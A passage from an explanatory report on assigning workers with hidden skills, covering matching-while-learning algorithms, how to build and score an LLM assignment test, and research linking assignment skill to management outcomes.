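The algorithm uses a fixed share of arrivals for exploration, giving each worker the available task they have tried least. It then estimates everyone's skills and calculates a price for each task, similar to those in the Hungarian method. From then on, each worker gets the available task with the highest estimated output minus price. The price keeps the algorithm from using up a task on one worker when others will need it more.

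Given enough arrivals, the result is, with high probability, at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2ε) times what an assigner with full information could reach. Here γ is the share of arrivals used for exploration, and ε is an upper bound on the average error in the skill estimates. If γ is 10% and ε is 5%, the bound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. More exploration lowers ε but raises γ.

Ho and Vaughan tested the algorithm with data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one setting, tasks were easy, medium or hard. In another, each worker had training in only one of three kinds of task. The algorithm beat random assignment and greedy algorithms in both settings, but its advantage over the greedy algorithms was larger when tasks varied in difficulty. This makes sense because experts are also good at easy tasks, so a greedy algorithm wastes them on those. When each worker can do only one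 kind of task, what suits the worker conflicts much less with what suits the team. A test that uses only such specialists would therefore show whether an assigner can find out who is good at what, but it would show little about whether the assigner understands comparative advantage.

Johari, Kamble and Kanoria (2016), in *Matching while Learning*, ask how much loss is unavoidable. In their model, the platform knows what types of workers exist and how often each type succeeds at each job, but not which type a new worker is. One of their examples has these success rates:

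| | Programming | Design | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Designer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Guru | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Programmers should do programming jobs, but gurus succeed at these just as often, so giving a worker only programming jobs never reveals whether the worker is a guru. The platform has to assign some other kind of job, which loses output if the worker is a programmer. Johari and colleagues call this a difficult type pair and show that such pairs are common when workers differ in more than one skill. Confirming that a worker is a guru loses no output in this example, because mixed jobs are among the best uses of a guru and also distinguish gurus from both other types.

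For a worker who does N jobs, the unavoidable loss is roughly a constant times ln N. For a programmer here, the constant is about 0.6, so the loss over 100 jobs is nearly 3 successful jobs, compared with the 50 that a programmer whose skills are known would complete. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long careers. It includes the loss from using up scarce design jobs, and it does not apply to gurus.

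Johari and colleagues' policy comes close to this minimum. It gives a new worker random jobs until the results support a reasonable guess about the worker's type, then chooses jobs that test the guess and lose the least value per unit of information, and then assigns jobs as if the guess were right. How certain the guess must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Mistaking a programmer for a guru does a lot of harm because it puts the worker on the wrong jobs permanently. Mistaking a guru for a designer does little harm, since design is also a good use of a guru when other workers can take the mixed jobs.

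In *The Economics of Crowd Organizations*, Acemoglu, Mostagir and Ozdaglar consider an employer who also doesn't know how difficult the tasks are. If the workers' skills are known, the best organisation is a hierarchy. Less skilled workers try each task first, and tasks they can't finish move up to more skilled workers. Experts then rarely spend time on easy tasks, and every failure reveals something about how hard the task is. Acemoglu and his coauthors find that a hierarchy with only two levels completes a substantial fraction of what the best one would.

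### Learning only what would change the decision

A good assigner can leave many of the workers' skills unknown. *Learning to Match* (2017) notes that an algorithm needs only enough information about the workers to pick the best ones for the tasks at hand.

In the running example, C produces 1 on task 3. The price proof gave this cell a value plus price of 3, and if the other outputs are known, A3-B1-C2 remains the only best assignment as long as C produces less than 3 there. An assigner who wrongly believes that C produces 0 or 2 loses nothing, but one who believes that C produces 5 chooses A2-B1-C3 and loses 2 units a round. Once the assigner is confident that C produces less than 3, further trials of C on task 3 waste output. Scoring the assigner on the accuracy of every estimate would reward those trials.

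*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to collecting data before making decisions. One application is dividing jobs among LLMs, where finding out how well a model does a job may require expensive human evaluation. The conventional approach is to collect data where the numbers from the candidate prediction models differ most. It would be better to consider how much those differences could worsen the final assignment, but that requires solving the assignment problem repeatedly.

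Wan and colleagues suggest instead rescaling every prediction to the same length and comparing only the directions, because multiplying all the figures in a matrix by the same positive number does not change the best assignment. In experiments on LLM job assignment and on diagnosing cardiovascular disease, their method reached the same decision quality with substantially less data. They prove that it can stop earlier than the conventional approach if the best prediction models lead to clearly better decisions than the others.

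Rescaling removes only some of the irrelevant uncertainty. If two predictions differ only because one gives worker A 4 more units on every task, they have different directions but lead to the same assignment when each worker gets one task. The method could still use data to resolve that difference.

### When can the best achievable result be computed?

If there is only one round, the tester simply averages the possible skill matrices, weighted by their probabilities, and solves the assignment problem for the average matrix. This works because the total output is the sum of the individual outputs.

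With several rounds, the tester can work backwards from the last. For every history that could precede it, the tester calculates what a perfect reasoner would believe and finds the assignment with the highest expected output. The tester then does the same for each earlier round in turn, back to the first, but also counts the value of what each assignment would reveal. The figure of 93.17 comes from this kind of calculation.

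The number of histories grows quickly. If three workers can each succeed or fail, there are 6 assignments and 8 possible results, so each round can go 48 ways. Five rounds have about 255 million histories, and ten have about 65 quadrillion. Combining histories that lead to the same beliefs helps, but not enough for large problems. Johari and colleagues can write their problem as a linear program, but the program is so complex that they analyse the limit as careers grow long instead.

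When the best possible result can't be calculated exactly, the tester can still find bounds on it. The expected result of any learning rule that the tester can simulate is a lower bound. The full-information optimum is an upper bound, and the tester can tighten it by replacing its first-round value with the expected output of the best assignment for the average matrix, since no assigner can expect more before seeing any results. In the case with two possible assignments, this gives 8 + 4 × 10 = 48, which equals the best achievable result.

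In the three-worker case with hidden names, the same calculation gives 17.67 + 4 × 19 = 93.67. A simple rule that always chooses the highest expected output and breaks ties in favour of learning averages 93.00. The best achievable result therefore lies between 93.00 and 93.67, which the tester can establish without finding the perfect strategy.

Both the exact calculation and these limits require the tester to specify how likely each skill matrix is. Without these probabilities, no single strategy is best, because an assigner who happens to start with A3-B1-C2 will beat every careful learner on the running example but do worse on some other matrix. Bandit theory avoids this problem with guarantees that hold for every matrix, but those guarantees are almost uninformative for a run of five rounds.

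## How would a hidden-skill assignment test be built and scored?

A tester who writes the program that generates the skill matrices knows the probability of each matrix. The same program can hide the matrix from the AI, answer the AI's questions, record its choices and compute the score.

### A test that would run on a laptop

One possible design has six steps. The numbers are only examples.

1. The program draws a skill matrix for six workers and six tasks. It contains 36 outputs and allows 720 assignments, few enough to check them all.
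2. The AI receives the workers' names, a description of each task, the objective (the highest total output) and a budget of 12 interview questions, 6 paid trials and 5 rounds of work.
3. The AI uses its questions and trials as it likes. In a trial, one worker does a small piece of one task, and the program reports the result with some random variation.
4. Before each round of work, the AI writes down its estimate of all 36 outputs and then gives every worker a task.
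5. The program works out what each worker produces, shows the results to the AI and starts the next round.
6. After the last round, the program computes the optimum, the random average and the normalised score, and starts again with a new matrix.

The running example would be too small for this budget, because nine questions with honest, exact answers would reveal the whole matrix.

### How the AI learns about the workers

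The AI has two sources of information before work begins and gets a third once work is under way. A tester could add a fourth, a file of past work. Each source requires something different from the AI.

| Source | What the AI has to do well |
|---|---|
| Interviews | Ask about skills that could change the assignment, and turn vague answers into estimates |
| Past work | Infer skills from old results, allowing for who was given the harder jobs |
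| Paid trials | Decide which uncertainty is worth paying to remove |
| Results on the job | Weigh output in this round against better assignments later |

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) provides a precedent for learning through conversation. Two players act as conference organisers who match eight reviewers with eight papers. Every reviewer-paper pair has a random score from 0 to 100, and each player sees each score with probability 0.4. The players therefore have to talk to combine what they know, and about a third of the scores remain hidden from both. Their reward is the value of their final matching divided by the value of the best matching they could find with their combined knowledge.

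Real organisers would not read out scores, so the program multiplies each player's scores by a different secret number. Players can still say that one reviewer is much better than another. However, they can easily undo the scaling, because on average both players see about ten of the same scores, and comparing their figures for one of these is enough to convert the rest.

Lin and colleagues' players talk about the reviewers, but in a hidden-skill test the workers can talk about themselves. *StaffPro* shows how to simulate this. Its program takes a worker's true skill level and adds a random error and a lasting bias, which depends on who is judging whom on which skill. An LLM then puts some of the results into words. On a scale of seven skill levels, the bias and the random error each had a standard deviation of 1.5 levels. An assigner can average out random errors by collecting more opinions,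 but asking the same person again does not remove that person's bias. When the simulation switched off the bias after 1,000 time steps, the errors in the estimates fell sharply. A tester who includes lasting bias can see whether the AI checks what people say against the work they produce.

Some systems that divide work among LLMs run trials before the real work begins. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026), each model first answers questions with known answers, because a few rounds of work provide too few observations for reliable estimates. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) estimates how well a model suits a task from its results on similar trial tasks, then updates the estimate using results from the real work. If the trials are similar but not identical to the real tasks, a test also shows whether the AI can judge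 how well trial results predict performance on those tasks.

The limit on questions determines how selective the AI has to be. If questions are unlimited and carry no penalty, and the answers are exact, the AI can ask about every worker and every task, and then only has to calculate the best assignment. Some of Lin and colleagues' human players shared everything they could see, which led to exceptionally long conversations. If the AI can ask only 12 questions about 36 outputs, it has to decide which skills matter. The tester can also deduct units of output for each question, so that an AI that asks too many loses points.

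What the test measures also depends on which rounds count. In the scheduling test by Fish and colleagues, an LLM has up to 100 attempts to find a stable matching, and after each one it learns about a few blocking pairs. Only the last matching counts. The prompt for the hundredth attempt identifies it as the last, so that the model does not use it to explore. Under this rule, exploring does not lower the score, which measures only whether the model eventually finds a good answer. If all rounds count, as in the six-step design, the AI also has to decide when exploring is worth the lost output.

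### Where the output was lost

Suppose an AI manages workers A, B and C from the running example. It has learned most of the matrix correctly, but it believes that B produces 6 on task 1 and 2 on task 3, when the true figures are 8 and 4. The best assignment under these beliefs is A3-B2-C1, but the AI chooses A1-B2-C3. The workers then produce only 90% of the output given in the matrix.

| | Output | Loss |
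|---|---|---|
| Optimum, A3-B1-C2 | 19 | |
| True output of the best assignment under the AI's beliefs, A3-B2-C1 | 18 | 1 (learning) |
| True output of the assignment it chose, A1-B2-C3 | 16 | 2 (assignment) |
| Output delivered | 14.4 | 1.6 (execution) |

The learning loss is the output lost through wrong beliefs about skills, the assignment loss is the output lost through a poor choice given those beliefs, and the execution loss is the output lost because workers do not produce the amounts in the matrix. The three losses add up to 4.6, the full difference between the optimum and the result.

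In this example, the mistake about B on task 1 causes all the learning loss. If the AI had been wrong only about task 3, it would have lost nothing. Wan and colleagues measure the loss from wrong predictions in the same way, but with costs instead of outputs.

The split does not show how much the AI would gain from correcting one mistake. The AI may have chosen A1-B2-C3 by always taking the largest number left in its table. If so, correct beliefs would not have raised the output, because the same shortcut gives A1-B2-C3 on the true matrix. The learning loss would have been 0 and the assignment loss 3.

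The program has a record of everything the AI was told, so it can further divide the learning loss into loss from missing evidence and loss from misreading evidence. Suppose the AI never asked about B on task 1 and never tried B there. If outputs in such matrices average 5, a perfect reasoner would assume 5 for the missing figure, and the assignments that look best on that basis are actually worth 18. The loss of 1 is then due to missing evidence. If the AI had seen B produce 8 on task 1 in an exact trial, the same loss would be due to misreading the evidence. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) divides the loss more finely for studies of people, with separate losses for starting from the wrong assumptions, failing to take in information, updating beliefs badly and choosing the wrong action. It also warns that these explanations hold only if participants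 understand the problem, so the tester should check that the AI can restate the objective and the rules.

Execution loss should be recorded separately. In a simulation, the tester decides how much the workers deliver, so the loss is evidence about the AI only if the AI's instructions affect their output. In that case, the tester can run the same assignment with standard instructions and compare the outputs.

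### Asking for the AI's estimates

The tester needs the AI's written estimates to tell a learning loss from an assignment loss. The program can run the Hungarian algorithm on those estimates and look up the resulting assignment in the true matrix, which gives the figure of 18 that separates the two losses. If several assignments tie for best under the estimates and the AI picks one of them, it is fair to count the assignment loss as zero.

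In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar split on simpler decisions. They showed LLMs a set of past cases, then used separate prompts to ask for the probability of an outcome in a new case and for a decision with stated costs. Several leading models made no mistakes when the cases had at most one feature. With more features, most of their losses came from wrong probabilities. GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off also lost a lot by making decisions that were poor given its own probabilities. The size of each kind of loss therefore varies between models, and even between settings of the same model.

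The assignment loss can be negative. An AI might state the wrong figures for B but still choose A3-B1-C2, which gives a learning loss of 1 and an assignment loss of −1. It may have been lucky, or it may have acted on better estimates than it wrote down. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the probabilities LLMs state are a "useful directional measurement of belief", but that LLMs do not necessarily act on those probabilities.

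One way to investigate is to give the AI its estimates back. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked only for a decision. With a medium level of reasoning, it reliably chose correctly, which suggests that it had lost earlier mainly because its decisions did not match the probabilities it had stated. Without reasoning, it chose correctly only 87% to 90% of the time. In an assignment test, the tester can give a fresh copy of the AI its own table of estimates. If it now chooses A3-B2-C1, it can solve the problem but did not use those figures the first time. If it chooses A1-B2-C3 again, it has trouble with the assignment itself.

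Writing the table might also change the choice, since an AI that has just written down 36 numbers may be more likely to calculate with them. To avoid this, the tester can duplicate the conversation before each round and ask one copy for estimates and the other for an assignment. A tester with access to the model's internals may not need to ask for estimates. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decodes beliefs from a model's internal representations and compares them with its actions. Reasoning brought actions closer to the decoded beliefs, even though the beliefs became less certain. However, the decoding may be wrong.

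People also find it hard to report what they know. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) reanalysed an experiment in which people took in much of the information in a chart but struggled to express it as a probability. Some reporting errors matter less in assignment tests, since doubling every figure leaves the best assignment unchanged.

### What to compare the score with

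A score means little without at least four baselines, all run on the same matrices:

- random choice;
- greedy choice based on estimated outputs;
- a simple estimator joined to a solver;
- the best achievable result.

The third baseline can be a short program that averages the results for each worker and task, fills in the overall average where it has no results, and runs the Hungarian algorithm. Lin and colleagues use much the same idea to filter their games. They assume 50 for every score a player hasn't seen, calculate what each player could achieve alone, and keep a game only if combining the players' knowledge gives at least 1.25 times as much.

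The running example shows why the comparison matters. As in the earlier case, the assigner knows the three rows of the matrix but not which row belongs to which worker, and sees every worker's output after each of five rounds.

| Assigner | Expected total | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Learns who is who, then assigns greedily | 81.67 | −1.00 |
| Chooses at random | 88.33 | 0 |
| Learns who is who, then uses a solver | 93.67 | 0.80 |
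| Knows everything from the start | 95.00 | 1.00 |

The best achievable score here is 0.80, and the short program reaches it, so an AI that scores 0.80 has shown nothing beyond what the program can do. In a better test, the best achievable score would be higher than the program's. In the six-worker design, the program cannot understand interviews, so an AI that understands them well should be able to score higher.

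### If the AI can write code

An AI that can run code can put its estimates in a table and call a standard solver instead of solving the assignment problem itself. Fish and colleagues did not give their models this option, but they mention a Python interpreter as a possible addition. Lin and colleagues suggest tools for the optimisation step. *StaffPro* already leaves scheduling to a separate algorithm, because its author expected an LLM to do it poorly alone.

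If the AI can use a solver, the assignment loss should almost disappear, provided that the AI recognises the problem and uses its own estimates. The test then mainly measures how well the AI discovers hidden skills. If the evidence is all numerical, code can do much of that too, for example with the upper-confidence rule. Some of the evidence should therefore be in ordinary language, such as interviews or written reviews, which the AI has to interpret before a solver can help.

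Running the test both with and without code is worthwhile. The version without code shows whether the model can work out an assignment unaided. The version with code matters more for an inability argument, because anyone who used the model to organise a harmful plan could give it a solver.

### Matrices that make the test too easy

A matrix can look varied and still make every assignment equally good. Suppose the program gives three workers general abilities of 3, 2 and 1, and adds 5, 3 and 0 for three tasks, with more for easier tasks. The outputs range from 1 to 8, but every assignment totals 14 because it includes each worker's ability and each task's bonus exactly once.

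Multiplying ability by the value of the task has a different drawback, which is that greedy choice always finds the best assignment. That assignment puts the most able worker on the most valuable task, the next most able on the next most valuable, and so on. To make comparative advantage matter, the program can draw part of the output independently for each pairing of worker and task. The tester can then discard matrices in which random or greedy choice comes too close to the optimum, as long as they calculate the best achievable result for the matrices that remain.

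Nearly flat matrices also make normalised scores unstable. In the running example, the optimum is only 1.33 above the random average, so a random change of one unit in output moves the score by 0.75. The tester can reduce the problem by scoring choices with the figures in the matrix and counting random variation in output separately. The tester can also pool matrices by adding up the gains over random choice and dividing by the sum of the largest possible gains. Suppose an AI scores −1.25 on the running example and 0.9 on a matrix where the optimum is 10 units above random. The plain average is −0.18, which is worse than chance, but the pooled score is 0.65.

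The AI may also guess the pattern behind the matrices. If workers with "finance" in their job titles are always best at budgets, it can score well without learning anything about the individual workers. To check for this, a tester can run the AI with no questions, trials or feedback. Its average score should be close to 0. Job titles are informative in real life, so a tester may want to keep some of these clues, but then has to calculate the best achievable result for an assigner who knows what they mean.

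Training can hide the same weakness. When Sun and colleagues rewarded models only for good decisions, the models' decisions improved, but their stated beliefs did not improve to match. The researchers suggest the models may have learned a shortcut. If a model makes good choices in an assignment test but gives poor estimates, that would be a reason to try a new generator.

### Workers who explain too much

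If an LLM plays the workers, they may volunteer their strengths and weaknesses before the AI asks. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found this problem in tests of customer-service agents. When they kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The customers' most common failure was giving information too early. In one case, the customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Giving information early made little difference to the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A score based only on results would not show that the agent had less to find out.

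Jain and Sandhu used one LLM both to write the criteria for the customers and to grade them, so their counts of failures are less certain than the differences in the agent's score. Other studies also found that simulated users can make results less reliable. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found the simulators too cooperative, which made the agents look better than they did with people. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made agents look worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

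The safest remedy is to keep the matrix away from the model that plays the worker. When the AI asks B about task 1, the program can give that model only a vague or slightly inaccurate description of B's skill on task 1, so the worker cannot reveal anything else. Workers who lie to get a better task require a different kind of test.

### How many matrices are enough?

Some matrices are harder than others, so an average over a few of them may be misleading. Suppose an AI's scores vary between matrices with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 12 matrices, the average is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction, and with 100 by about 0.08. Playing more rounds on the same 12 matrices does not solve the problem, because an AI that happens to suit those matrices will keep doing well.

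Fish and colleagues gave every model the same 12 random problems at each of three difficulty levels, which makes comparisons between models more reliable. At the easiest level of their scheduling test, three of the best models had nearly perfect scores, and only larger problems separated them. More easy problems would not have helped much, so a tester should try a few matrix sizes before deciding how many matrices to run. Because a program generates the matrices, running more mainly takes more of the AI's computing time.

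## Do people who assign well also manage well?

A program can score assignments exactly, but the score is evidence about leadership only if good assigners also tend to be good managers. Economists have tested this on people in laboratories, in grocery stores and in a multinational firm. They find that good assigners manage somewhat better, but better assignments seem to be only part of the reason.

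### Inside the Assignment Game

The Assignment Game, designed by Caplin and colleagues, has three or four fictional workers. It first shows them one at a time. Each screen gives the worker's output on every task for one day and disappears after two seconds. Output varies from day to day, so participants have to work out what each worker produces on average. The game then goes through the days again with all the workers side by side, at three seconds a screen. The figures then disappear, and participants have ten seconds to submit their assignment.

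Americans in the study played 16 of these puzzles, half with three workers and half with four. Danes played a short version with five. In the paper's worked example, the best assignment produces 18, guessing averages 15, and the sample answer produces 16, a normalised score of 0.33.

The American answers show how often people took the shortcut of assigning workers one by one in the order they appear. These figures leave out two puzzles in which the shortcut happens to be right:

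| Answer | Three workers | Four workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best assignment | 52% | 43% |
| Assignment that the shortcut gives | 18% | 23% |
| All other assignments together | 30% | 34% |

Random guessing would find the best assignment 17% of the time with three workers and 4% with four. With four workers, the last row covers 22 wrong answers, so people chose each one about 1.5% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the shortcut. If people went wrong mainly by misreading numbers or mixing up workers, their mistakes would be spread more evenly.

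The game tests less than a hidden-skill test would. In the theory behind it, a manager decides which workers to watch, for how long, and what to ask them, but in the game everyone sees the same figures for the same length of time. The workers and tasks have neutral labels, so nobody can guess that an accountant will be good at budgets. Participants can lose output by misjudging the averages or assigning workers badly, but not by failing to investigate the right worker. They have no execution loss either, because the fictional workers always do their assigned tasks.

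### Assignment skill and income

Caplin and colleagues compared the scores with people's incomes. Their American sample was 1,008 full-time workers aged 25 to 55, recruited online and paid partly according to their results. Their Danish sample was 2,297 employed people in the same age range, invited at random from the population register. Only 6.5% of those invited responded. The researchers took the Danes' incomes from government records.

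Americans who scored one standard deviation higher earned $6,006 a year more on average, or about 8% of the mean income in the sample. In Denmark the difference was $3,694, or about 6%. The American difference was still $5,227 after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, education, IQ, numeracy and a test of how well people resist tempting wrong answers.

The link was stronger in occupations that involve a lot of decision-making. In jobs at or above the 75th percentile for decision-making, a score one standard deviation higher went with 10% more income in the United States and 7% more in Denmark. In jobs at or below the 25th percentile, there was no link in either country. However, scientists, engineers, doctors and lawyers also make many decisions at work, so this result is not specifically about managers.

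Assignment Game scores had a correlation of 0.38 with scores on a non-verbal IQ test. Random error in both tests lowers this figure. Based on the paper's reported reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.72, the correlation would be about 0.52 without that error, so the two abilities overlap but are far from identical. When both scores were included in the same analysis of income, a score one standard deviation higher went with $5,012 more income for the Assignment Game and $1,601 more for IQ. Caplin and colleagues caution that in many versions of the analysis they cannot rule out that the two links are equally strong.

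The link between score and income also depended on how people reached their scores. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 15% more income among participants who never used the shortcut, but there was no significant link among those who used it four or more times. The shortcut sometimes produces a fairly good total by luck, so a high score reached that way is weaker evidence of skill.

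None of this shows that assignment skill causes higher income. The researchers did not change anyone's skill, and people in well-paid jobs full of decisions may get more practice. The scores are also a weak predictor of any one person's income. Alone, they explain only 1.8% of the variation in income in the American sample and 1.0% in the Danish one.

### Managers with real teams

Income is at best an indirect sign of good management. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues measured management directly in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), a laboratory experiment with 555 people, most of them graduate students. Each team had a manager and two workers, who sat side by side and solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems for several minutes. The manager decided who worked on which kind of problem, could change the assignment at any time, and also worked on some of the problems.

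The team's score was its score on the kind of problem it did worst on. In the three-worker example, this rule would favour the even shares of A3-B2-C1 over A3-B1-C2. Managers could see how well each member had done on each kind of problem in an earlier test, so they had something close to a skill matrix. They could also see the team's score, but not which kind of problem it came from. To find out, they had to ask the workers, who could see the score for the problems they were working on.

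To separate a manager's contribution from the team's ability, the researchers used the method described earlier for leaders, with four random teams for each manager and predictions based on the members' test results. The estimate of a manager's contribution is

average of (actual team score − predicted team score)

Suppose the predictions for a manager's four teams are 20, 24, 18 and 22 points, and the teams actually get 23, 25, 22 and 22. They beat the predictions by 3, 1, 4 and 0, so the manager's estimated contribution is the average, 2 points. Any one of these differences might be due to two workers who happened to get on well. But because the draw was random, such accidents do not systematically favour any manager, and they tend to cancel out over several teams. Four teams are too few to rate one manager precisely, but enough to test whether teams with the same manager have more in common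 than chance would explain.

Managers mattered about as much as workers. A manager one standard deviation better than average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or by 0.28 if the manager's own problem-solving ability counts as part of the contribution. Workers one standard deviation better at the problems raised it by 0.27. An earlier version, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2024), put the impact of good managers at roughly twice that of good workers, so the comparison depends a good deal on the analysis.

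All participants took the Assignment Game well before they came to the laboratory. In half of the sessions, a lottery decided who would manage, and in the other half the job went to the people who wanted it most. The correlations between their scores and their contributions can be compared with the correlations for income, which follow from the share of variation that Caplin and colleagues report:

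| Group | What the score predicts | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers | Income | 1,008 | 0.13 |
| Danish workers | Income | 2,297 | 0.10 |
| Managers chosen by lottery | Contribution to teams | 90 | 0.23 |
| Managers who wanted the job | Contribution to teams | 96 | 0.10 |

Among managers chosen by lottery, the Assignment Game predicted success about as well as a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), whose correlation with success was 0.22. No personality trait or demographic characteristic clearly predicted success in this group. With only 90 managers, the true correlation for the Assignment Game could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.42. Among managers who had wanted the job, the game's correlation was too small to distinguish from zero, but both groups are too small to show whether their correlations really differ. Luck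 also strongly affects the estimates of each manager's contribution, which lowers all these correlations.

Even a modest correlation can be useful for choosing managers. The researchers compared the top third of the lottery managers, ranked by Assignment Game score, with the people who had wanted the job. The high scorers' contributions were 0.7 standard deviations better. This is partly because wanting to manage didn't predict managing well. Teams whose managers had wanted the job did slightly worse than the others, although the difference could be due to chance.

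### What the good managers did

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues also found that good managers helped their teams by keeping track of which problems were holding the team back, matching workers to the problems that suited them, and keeping people motivated. Monitoring and motivation mattered more than assignment. Managers one standard deviation above average made monitoring errors about half as often as other managers.

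This ranking partly reflects the design of the task. Managers could see everyone's test results, so a sensible assignment was fairly easy to find. Extra points on one kind of problem were worthless while another kind was behind, so a manager who did not notice the delay could waste the whole team's work. If managers had needed to discover the workers' skills and the score had been a simple total, assignment would probably have mattered more.

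It is still odd that a test of assignment predicted success in a task where assignment mattered least. A likely explanation is that the Assignment Game also tests more general skills. Participants have to keep track of many numbers under time pressure and reconsider early choices when new information arrives, and so does a manager who monitors a team. Assignment scores can therefore correlate with management success even if the assignments themselves contribute little.

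Evidence from a retail company supports the same conclusion. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues gave the Assignment Game to managers at a firm that owns 500 grocery stores in a South American country, and combined the results with 28 months of sales records. Because some managers moved between stores, the researchers could estimate the manager's effect on sales separately from the store's. A manager one standard deviation above average raised sales by about 25%, or $4.1 million a year.

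Among the 94 managers in this part of the analysis, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the Assignment Game had manager effects that were 0.19 standard deviations higher on average. The intelligence test did not predict the manager effect here. Managers with high Assignment Game scores were also better at monitoring stock and avoiding empty shelves, so at least some of the link between Assignment Game scores and sales may have come from managing goods instead of people.

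The store results are weaker evidence of cause than the laboratory results. Headquarters decided who moved where, and only 12.9% of the 225 managers surveyed worked in more than one store during the period. The estimates are reliable only if headquarters did not send managers to stores that suited them particularly well, or to stores whose sales were about to change for other reasons. The researchers found no sign of either problem. Moves from weak stores to strong ones changed sales by about as much as moves in the other direction, and sales were steady before the moves.

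The researchers estimate that a store would sell 4.6% more if it filled a vacancy from the third of existing managers with the highest Assignment Game scores. A company can use the test to hire better managers without knowing why it works. But this correlation alone doesn't show that assigning well makes someone a good manager, because the test might be measuring attention to detail or general ability.

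### Human leaders with AI followers

The managers in the laboratory knew their workers' skills from the start. In the leadership experiment by Weidmann, Xu and Deming, the main difficulty was finding out what the followers knew. Its puzzles are hidden-profile tasks, in which each member holds clues that the others lack.

In one puzzle, a leader and three followers have to identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it, each from five possibilities. Each team member gets eight clues, four of which everyone gets. Some clues, such as the fish's lack of yellow spots, rule out an answer, and others are irrelevant. The followers can talk only to the leader, who questions them and then gives a probability for each answer. If the clues leave two possibilities, the correct response is 50% for each.

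Each of the 249 human leaders led six human teams and six teams of followers played by the LLM GPT-4o. About half of the leaders started with the human teams and half with the AI teams. As in the management experiment, the researchers drew the human teams at random, so the average result of a leader's teams estimates the leader's total effect. To separate leadership from skill at the puzzles, the researchers also compared the results with predictions based on each leader's typing speed, fluid intelligence and ability to solve similar puzzles alone.

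Leaders made a large difference. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a team's result by about 0.65 standard deviations, or about 0.55 after adjusting for the leader's own skills. The effect was similar for human and AI followers.

Leaders who did well with AI followers usually did well with people too. The correlation between the two results was 0.67, and the researchers estimate that it would be 0.81 if neither test contained random error. After they removed the effect of the leaders' own skills at the task, the error-corrected correlation was 0.69. The AI version therefore measured more than leaders' skill at logic puzzles. It cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human version, and the researchers did not have to bring groups of people together at the same time.

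The best predictor of success was how well leaders solved similar puzzles alone. Fluid intelligence, the ability to recognise emotions and the Assignment Game score also predicted success with both human and AI followers, while gender and ethnicity did not. Successful leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams and said "we" and "us" more often, but they did not write more words. Positive emotional language was associated with better results in human teams but not in AI teams, which suggests that AI followers may not respond to encouragement as people do.

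This experiment tests how leaders discover information, which the Assignment Game does not test. But the leaders did not have to give different people different tasks, so the experiment does not test assignment. Part of the high correlation may come from both versions using the same kind of puzzle. Weidmann, Xu and Deming call a comparison with leadership in real workplaces a crucial next step. The AI systems in the experiment were followers, so it does not show whether any of these links would hold for an AI leader.

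### Managers who move people to better jobs

In a large company, a manager can also help someone find a different job. Minni (2025) studied this in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, using the personnel records of a multinational consumer-goods firm. The records cover more than 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers in about 100 countries from 2011 to 2021.

Minni calls managers "high-flyers" if they first became managers by age 30, as 26% of them did. This measure does not depend on how their later teams performed, so it avoids calling managers good because their workers succeeded and then crediting the managers with that success. The firm regularly moves managers between teams to give them experience, so Minni could compare teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another. Both groups changed managers, so the disruption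 itself does not explain a difference between them. A team's earlier performance did not predict which kind of manager it would get.

Seven years after a high-flyer arrived, workers had made 40% more sideways moves within the firm than workers in the comparison teams. A sideways move might be from customer service to logistics, or from product development to quality control. Their pay was also 13% higher. Sales staff in 15 countries sold more three years after getting a high-flyer, by about a third of a standard deviation, which suggests that the higher pay wasn't just generosity by high-flyers.

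Workers who went from a high-flyer to an ordinary manager kept their gains. Minni argues that motivation and monitoring cannot easily explain this, because their effects should fade once the manager is gone. Teaching is not a good explanation either, since workers who have become better at their present job have less reason to leave it. A better match between worker and job can last for years without further effort from the manager who made it. Minni estimates that the sideways moves account for 64% of the gain in pay.

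That figure is less certain than the gain itself. The rotation of managers comes close to an experiment on who gets a high-flyer, but there was no similar experiment on which workers then changed jobs. In interviews, workers described good managers as mentors who gave feedback and helped them plan their careers. Such mentoring could make a worker more ambitious, and ambition could lead to both a new job and better pay. Some of the gain from mentoring would then be wrongly attributed to the job change. The estimate could also be too low, as Minni points out, because it leaves out promotions and cases where a good manager saw that a worker was already in the right job.

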